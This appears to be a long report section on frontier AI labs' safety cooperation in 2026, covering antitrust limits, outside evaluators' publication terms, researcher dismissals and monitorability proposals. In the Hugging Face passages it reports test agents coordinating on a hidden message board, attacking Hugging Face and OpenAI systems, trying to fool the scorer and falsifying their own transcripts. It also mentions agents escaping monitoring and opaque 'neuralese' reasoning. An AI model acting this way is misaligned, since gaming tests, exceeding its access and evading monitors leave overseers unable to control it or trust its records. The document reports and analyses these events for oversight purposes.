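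Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central US competition statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. These normally include agreements to fix prices or limit output.

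An agreement that restricts competition may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was harmful. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient with AI, where the potential harm is catastrophic and would mostly affect people who never bought the product. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to litigate for years to find out.

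The case is much less of a threat to joint research that leaves the companies free to compete. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, issued a statement on cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, the agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. The statement covered information such as the signatures of known attacks and ways to defend against them, but not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans.

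According to the same analysis, companies should define a joint project narrowly, keep making their own commercial decisions and check whether the project shuts anyone out. Publishing the results should also help, because customers and smaller competitors then learn what the participants learned. The Forum's agreement has some of these features, since it is narrow and mostly covers technical matters. But it is restricted to members, so a developer outside the Forum may not hear about a jailbreak that also works on its own model. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers, which would reduce this problem.

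### Test results and release dates

Two labs face a low legal risk if they share test results on released models, but a high one if they agree on when to release new models.

| | Sharing test results on released models | Agreeing when to release new models |
|---|---|---|
| What each lab learns | Faults in a product already on sale | Its rival's plans |
| What each lab may do next | Whatever it chooses | Only what the agreement allows |
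| Effect on customers | Safer products, and better information if the labs publish | Later products and less choice |
| Likely legal treatment | Rule of reason, if anyone sues | Possibly illegal per se |

Suppose OpenAI finds that a prompt makes Claude give instructions for a cyberattack. It tells Anthropic, which fixes the fault, and both companies publish the finding. Each is still free to cut its prices or launch a new model the next day. If they instead agree that neither will launch a model with similar abilities before June, they have limited output, even if they did so out of the same concern about cyberattacks.

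Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause work on any model that fails. Other developers would hear of the failure and pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. Felstead finds little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, but much more if the labs make a formal commitment. He considers separate contracts between each lab and the same auditor more defensible, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product.

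Felstead points out that firm commitments, compliance checks and penalties for cheating would make rivals trust a pause more, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

Test results on unreleased models are harder to classify. A warning that a model in training can find serious software flaws could help other labs prepare, but they would also learn how advanced their competitor's next product is and perhaps how soon to expect it. The Forum's category of dangerous capabilities could include such warnings. Mondaq's analysis lists discussions of model capabilities among those closer to the legal limit. The 2025 cross-evaluation and the contract reported in 2026 covered only models already on sale, so they did not raise this problem.

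It is hard to tell how much joint research the law has prevented, because the public will probably never hear of a project that a company's lawyers reject early. Felstead argues that legal uncertainty discourages labs from collaborating on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes similar fears within the labs and quotes Anthropic's request for official guidance on what safety coordination is permitted. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) also calls for clearer rules and protections. Still, the cross-evaluation and the Forum's agreement both went ahead under existing law.

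### The September 2026 talks and the proposed waiver

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow development of their most advanced systems. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

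Three days later, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company saw no need for a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He cited the airline industry as a precedent for competitors helping each other with safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). In his reported remarks, he did not say what the companies were discussing, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

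Amodei and Lehane may have had different activities in mind. The companies could probably discuss jailbreaks or ways to test models under existing law. But if the talks were about how fast each company should develop its next model, Lehane underestimated the legal risk.

Some critics suspected the large companies of using safety to protect their position. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind a waiver. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies did not need to coordinate to deliver safe products and that the law already permitted genuine collaboration on safety. In Mondaq's interpretation, he was concerned that an exemption could shelter cartel-like conduct.

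The critics could point to a July report in The Information that OpenAI and Anthropic were quietly pressing the government to extend its reviews of advanced models to competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI. Safety is an argument for reviewing every capable model, but the reviews would also burden companies trying to catch up.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a much narrower exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Forum members already share much of this information, so the bill would mainly make existing exchanges legally safer. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that lawmakers had added it to an annual defence bill. Claims Journal reported that Congress had only a slim chance of passing any of the AI proposals by the end of the year.

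Some companies may have wanted more than Amodei publicly requested. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

### Where the Justice Department and the FTC stand

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He called this his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He was objecting to companies seeking both at once, so his remarks do not show how the FTC would treat a joint safety test.

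Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, was more open to discussion. He said two days later that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that any leading lab with a concern could have a meeting, but none had asked for one. This is hard to reconcile with Law360's account unless the companies approached other officials or contacted the department later.

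The two agencies were already revising their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Mercatus Center urged them to give companies more certainty about joint work, including safety testing and common standards.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about AI safety cooperation. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, and many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The department normally publishes these letters, so a letter on cross-testing could also give the public a rare description of its terms.

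The Department of Justice (2026) published AI guidance on 3 December, but it concerns how prosecutors will judge companies' internal compliance programmes. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the memo creates no new legal obligations. The article does not mention collaboration between competitors.

The same day, administration officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to discuss the safety accord they had signed in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These commitments are easier to defend than a joint pause because they concern each company's own controls and do not require the companies to limit output.

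Official guidance would not fully protect the companies. Agencies issue it to explain how they intend to use their own powers, and courts may find it persuasive, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

### A joint statement as evidence in court

On 18 September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. They alleged that the companies had agreed to slow AI development, reducing the value of their subscriptions. They cited as evidence Amodei's essay and the supportive public replies that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made the same day. The plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and praising a rival's essay does not clearly amount to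 one.

The plaintiffs also cited a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). This appears to be the open letter that more than 1,300 employees signed. The signatories were asking for government action, and US law generally protects competitors who do that together, but the plaintiffs presented the letter as an early sign of coordination.

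Lawyers who review joint papers now have a reason to check what the signatories say about the pace of development, even when a paper contains no trade secrets. They probably prefer a request to governments over a promise between companies. That may be another reason the position paper published ten days after the lawsuit addressed its proposals to policymakers.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Anthropic appears to have done so on 30 November, when it postponed the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Within hours, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But the plaintiffs had treated a similar series of public statements in September as evidence of a pact.

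## Outside evaluators and control over what they publish

Rival labs can avoid many of these legal and commercial problems by giving access to the same outside evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research. The evaluator studies each lab separately, so the labs don't have to show each other anything, and each negotiates only with the evaluator.

Several evaluators already work with competing developers. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in trials of risk assessment. Apollo Research assessed Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July, according to its *Scheming research*.

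METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each developer separately and combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. The first Frontier Risk Report followed in 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Each company could anonymise facts about itself, so readers cannot always tell which company a finding applies to.

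### The risk of carrying secrets between labs

An evaluator who has worked inside two labs could pass one lab's secrets to the other, even by accident. Someone who learned at OpenAI that a training method had failed might reveal the failure at Anthropic by asking pointed questions about the method. Evaluators also change jobs, as Mikita Balesni did when he left Apollo for OpenAI.

The risk is greatest with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the labs were discussing two precautions in October 2026. Lab employees would watch embedded teams, and evaluators embedded at one lab could not work at another at the same time.

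OpenAI had already tried supervising outside evaluators closely that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. Both worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Such rules make it hard to copy files, but they can't stop researchers from remembering what they saw. They may also make employees less frank, since a colleague is listening.

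A bar on serving two labs at once would have greater drawbacks. A team that spent four months at each of four labs would need 16 months, and its findings from the first lab would be out of date by the end. An evaluator could use separate teams instead, but they would have to keep their findings from each other, which would make comparisons harder. METR was investigating incidents at Anthropic in October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and signed a new agreement with OpenAI in November. Any bar the labs have adopted therefore probably applies to individuals, not whole organisations.

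### How METR and Redwood's Hugging Face report was cleared

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case of clearance for an outside evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had set up a shared message board and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were mostly looking for clues about how to fool the automated scorer.

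Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood joined them under contract. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They and OpenAI settled on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the outside investigators to look only at 7–13 July. The investigators said the agreed period began on 26 June, though nearly all their material dated from 7 July or later. They could not examine the message boards that agents had used during training since May, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards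 and internal investigation.

METR had wanted outside investigators of such incidents to have the ability to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In this case, the team could not run the main model, an unreleased research system. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The team could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but it could request data and spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

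The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits, and sent OpenAI a new draft after each one.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | New draft sent | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | 1 August | Comments on 2 August |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 7 August | Comments and redactions on 12 August |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 19 August | Comments and redactions on 20 August, redactions and final edits on 24 August |

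The investigators also sent revised versions between these rounds. They published on 26 August, at the same time as OpenAI published its own report. OpenAI had read their drafts and used their findings, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

### How the investigators found the gaps in their data

OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the attack, so the investigators could not tell how much was missing. On 3 August, they proposed using a broader set of data but offered to continue with the transcripts they had, as long as they could describe the limits of that data. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing transcripts because assembling the broader set would have taken substantial time.

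Wijk and colleagues then tested how complete their data were. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They succeeded for only three of the 15. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

In the second draft, the investigators acknowledged that they had seen only a minority of the activity and could be missing important events. OpenAI responded by collecting a larger set of transcripts and inviting the investigators back. When they repeated the test on the new transcripts, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author.

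On the third visit, the investigators discovered that agents had learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsifications, though all the ones the investigators found were small tests. If the team had published after two visits, readers would not have known that agents had tampered with some of the evidence.

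The right to describe gaps in the evidence therefore proved valuable. OpenAI could have let the team publish the admission that most of the activity was missing, but that would have weakened a report meant to reassure the public, so it provided better data.

Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They checked samples by hand but could not rule out that its answers were deceptive.

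### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI agreed that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information from their report. The two sides tried to agree on how to describe each cut, and the investigators could warn readers if OpenAI had removed something important without such a description. They stated on the report's first page that OpenAI had made no such cuts.

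This assurance covers only the cuts that the report does not mention. For example, the investigators noted that OpenAI had removed some details of how it trained and used the main model, but they did not say whether this cut mattered. It may have, because one researcher told the team that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some situations, which could partly explain why hundreds of them joined an attack they knew was outside their assigned task.

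The investigators were more reassuring about OpenAI's redactions concerning container resets, in which an agent's computer returned to an earlier state. OpenAI removed the number of resets and details of how agents had studied them, but the investigators did not consider this important for understanding the incident. They also warned that they might have rounded some of the reset figures in a way they had chosen not to describe.

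OpenAI also limited the public report to 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning text. The private report contained more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They put paraphrases in curly brackets and marked the phrases whose meaning they had guessed. They left out one passage about whether an agent thought its method of falsifying commands would fool the scorer, because it was not among the 30 they had chosen and they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

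The limit protects OpenAI against distillation, though 70 more short excerpts would have been of little use to a company trying to copy a model. A competitor might have learned more from them about how OpenAI's models reason, and OpenAI cited intellectual property as its justification.

### What influenced the investigators

OpenAI's comments on the report covered more than confidential information. In response, Wijk and colleagues corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They did not list the changes, so readers cannot tell whether any made OpenAI look better.

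The investigators were unusually candid about the pressure they felt. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" they made during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their conclusions, and praised OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data.

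This admission is better evidence of the problem than an outsider's suspicion, and it makes the report somewhat more credible. Few authors disclose such pressure, although most evaluators who need continued access probably feel it. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess.

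METR and Redwood accepted stricter publication terms for the review of OpenAI's monitoring system, which overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. CNA reported that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, though they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI had good reason to keep some details private, since the review had found ways for agents to escape monitoring. But readers of the summary could not tell how much was missing, whereas readers of the Hugging Face report largely could.

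### The October 2026 negotiations

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. The companies were worried about trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on, according to one of the sources.

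Anthropic replied that the claim did not accurately describe all its discussions, so the claim may still be accurate for some of them. The company said it had made clear in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before that the evaluators control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. It kept the right to approve reports only when the evaluator was new to it.

OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. That practice matches the terms of the Hugging Face report but not those of the monitoring review. It also differs from the terms of METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve. OpenAI may have changed its policy after June, or it may have been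 describing only what it wanted from new agreements.

Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator cannot publish confidential information without the lab's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but their effect depends on what counts as confidential. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models. Under that definition, an evaluator who found that an unreleased model gave deceptive answers would need OpenAI's consent to quote them, even if she had full control over her conclusions.

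In September, evaluators set out their minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide, they also argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. The White House accord signed later that month called for independent evaluation but set no rules for conducting it, so evaluators had to negotiate these conditions with each lab.

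### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. It said the work would support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Evaluator | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees it can interview |
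| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Covers one training run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training and help fix faults | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

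In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quoted Apollo's terms at length. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask them to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

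OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo sees only material about the models, periods and questions the two have agreed on, and must send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). These limits matter more than the redaction rules because they can keep Apollo from learning about a problem at all.

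Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers about the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing one employee's mistake as fact, and it gives OpenAI a little more reason to respond.

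Apollo's terms are better than those of the Hugging Face report, which let OpenAI redact any non-public information. But the ban on removing findings merely because they are unfavourable will be hard to enforce. The most damaging findings are likely to rest on confidential training data or code, so OpenAI would have a legitimate reason to remove the evidence, leaving readers unable to check the conclusion.

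METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and conduct its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a second, wider study of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer one in early 2027 on how test results affect decisions to release models.

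Goodfire appears to be the least independent of the four. Thezvi thought its task looked much like contract work and cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion. According to that report, Goodfire turned the offer down.

### Whether the agreements kept OpenAI's promise

In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Thezvi welcomed the four projects but judged that they fell well short of this. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, can speak only to certain people and will stay for a limited time. None of the four projects is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

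Balesni, whom OpenAI had dismissed by then, said he had seen outside evaluators negotiate with the company for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why evaluators still had to negotiate after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could often approve individual members of the research teams and gave each evaluator different terms. The article disclosed that Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI could use the approval right to keep out a critic, though the right also has an obvious security purpose. The different terms will make the four reports harder to compare, but some variation is inevitable because a study of monitoring records needs different access from a study of a model's internal workings.

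OpenAI said it tried to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the integrity of the assessments, and noted that such work has no standard rules yet. It called the agreements a first phase. The critics' case is strongest if these terms become permanent. As a trial, the agreements let outsiders see training runs and internal models, which the 2025 exchange with Anthropic did not.

### Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty

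In September, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic said embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, allowing them to observe training, talk to staff and study how the company builds and deploys its models. The company was still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report their findings.

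Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. The open letter opposed this kind of commercial tie. A damaging report from Faculty could put Accenture's other business with Anthropic at risk. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report".

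Nonprofit evaluators are vulnerable in a different way, because they depend on AI companies for access. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, but it needs the companies' permission to see anything non-public, and it accepts free use of their models. Losing access to one lab would harm METR more than it would harm a large consultancy. Anthropic has been discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own funding, but the nonprofits would still depend on Anthropic for access.

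It is unclear whether Anthropic will treat Faculty as a new evaluator whose reports it can approve. METR has had better terms. When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the public summary, but METR approved the final text.

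## The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers in 2026

Contracts determine what outside evaluators can publish, but much of the work happens earlier, in calls, messages and unfinished drafts. Such contact was central to a dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026, when the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three people for mishandling sensitive information but did not name them, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

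### What the three worked on

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and on what the three later called "cross-company work" to keep models monitorable, according to the Associated Press (2026). Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, coined the term "pacing" for slowing advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story. All three had signed the 2025 paper on monitorability by Korbak and colleagues.

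The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. That summer, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies to rule these designs out. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

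By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt. METR had contracted Greenblatt for the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak was also in contact with him, on OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

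On 1 September, The Information published its story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff questioned several employees, including the three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal messages to disappear. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential, and METR has since hired him.

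### The two accounts

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with an outside party through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety groups | He never shared company secrets | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
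| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, asked OpenAI to remove it, and opened a sensitive message by mistake | The access itself was not a problem |

Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express (2026). He believed the real reason for his dismissal was that he had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

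On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied leaking to The Information or dealing with outsiders beyond the scope of their jobs, Financial Express reported. They urged OpenAI to honour its promise to embed outside auditors, keep its models monitorable, and let its safety researchers continue to talk openly with the rest of the field. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups.

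OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter". They denied that raising concerns had played any part in the dismissals. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

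OpenAI has not disclosed what the information was, who received it or what the further breach involved. It told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not link the dismissals to METR (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It also has not publicly accused the three of being The Information's source.

Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* argued that the reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed for each person even though OpenAI dismissed all three at the same time. However, one investigation can find different breaches by different people, and employers often have legal reasons to keep the details private. OpenAI also had grounds to worry about spying. Weeks earlier, the authorities had arrested a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at the company, according to Free Press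 Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

There is some evidence that OpenAI tolerated criticism. thezvi noted that Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad he was allowed to say so. Balesni had promoted Greenblatt's proposal in front of Pachocki. But a company can tolerate criticism among its staff and still punish them for taking it to outsiders. OpenAI may also have acted in good faith and made a mistake. Part of Balesni hoped that the cause was just "a badly executed investigation" after an exhausting summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

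Neither side disputes that Korbak talked to Greenblatt on Signal, or that talking to METR was part of his work. They disagree about whether the researchers stayed within what OpenAI allowed and whether they disclosed anything confidential.

### Drafts, calls and messages

OpenAI reviewed complete drafts of METR and Redwood's Hugging Face report. Before writing those drafts, the investigators needed someone at OpenAI to answer questions and explain the data. OpenAI could not have reviewed each of those exchanges in the same way, because checking a single draft could take several days.

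Employees in Korbak's position therefore work under a general permission. It may cover some people, subjects, information and channels but not others, so an employee can comply with it in one respect and breach it in another. By Balesni's account, OpenAI had allowed him to talk to Greenblatt about the proposal, so it had approved both the person and the subject. But permission to discuss a proposal does not clearly include sharing a copy. Balesni had also kept his managers informed, according to the letter, but it is not known whether any of them checked the version he shared.

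Greenblatt's two roles made it harder to see what Korbak could tell him. He had a right to some confidential information about the agents that attacked Hugging Face because he was METR's contractor, but he had also written a proposal about model design, and in that role he was an outsider with no evident right to know OpenAI's plans. If he had asked Korbak why one of the agents wrote so little before acting, the answer might have helped the investigation but also revealed something about how OpenAI builds its models. Korbak would have had to decide on the spot whether he could give it.

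Disappearing messages make such a case very hard to settle afterwards, because they erase the record that might have shown whether the researchers kept OpenAI's secrets. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they do limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone.

Having an author remove sensitive details herself is different from company clearance, partly because she can only remove the secrets she recognises. For example, a proposal that companies avoid a certain design may contain no confidential facts, but if an OpenAI employee circulates it shortly before a launch, a reader may guess that OpenAI is considering that design. A reviewer who knows the launch plans is more likely to notice this risk.

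Clearance also records which version the company approved, and makes the company responsible if the reviewer missed something. An author who edits the text alone can offer only her own assurance that she removed enough. But a reviewer may also cut material that is merely inconvenient. Balesni wanted to rule out designs that could give OpenAI a commercial advantage, so the company had an interest in weakening or delaying his text.

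OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him he would have received just a warning if he had not also written a memo about security. If he is right, employees cannot predict the penalty for an informal disclosure from the disclosure alone.

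Written rules would remove some of this uncertainty. When Anthropic gave METR's staff nearly the same access as an employee in October 2026, it said its own staff should share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures, which Anthropic considered especially likely to leak. Under such a rule, an employee at least knows which subjects to avoid. OpenAI's research leaders did not mention the request for clear rules in their public reply of 9 October.

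### The proposed commitment on monitorability

Balesni and his colleagues wanted AI companies to agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's written reasoning. The Journal did not name any other company that helped draft the proposal or agreed to it. No company is publicly known to have signed such a commitment.

OpenAI's research leaders supported the idea in general terms, agreeing with the letter that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". Pachocki had also warned in September about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Neither statement commits OpenAI to anything specific, such as a limit on how much a model may reason without writing. Thezvi pointed out that OpenAI would have said it supported the letter's requests whether or not it did.

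Redwood Research has also published a version based on disclosure. Its *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* asks companies to report regularly on whether their architectures allow complex reasoning that never appears in the text, or hidden communication between copies of a model. Outsiders would verify the information. It is not clear whether the proposal grew out of the draft that Balesni circulated.

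Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure part of this, building on work by Google DeepMind. Opaque serial depth is roughly the number of steps a model can compute in a row without writing anything a person could read. In a simplified count, a model with 100 layers can take about 100 steps before it has to produce a word, or about 1,000 if it runs the same layers ten times. A company could publish this figure without releasing the whole design, though competitors would still learn something from it.

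A ban would protect monitorability more directly, but it would be harder to enforce. Participants in an online discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, debated how to word a ban on "neuralese", a nickname for reasoning in numbers instead of words. One suggested letting a blocked company continue once it had improved its monitoring enough. A critic replied that companies would fight over what counted as enough, and that the decision would always favour release.

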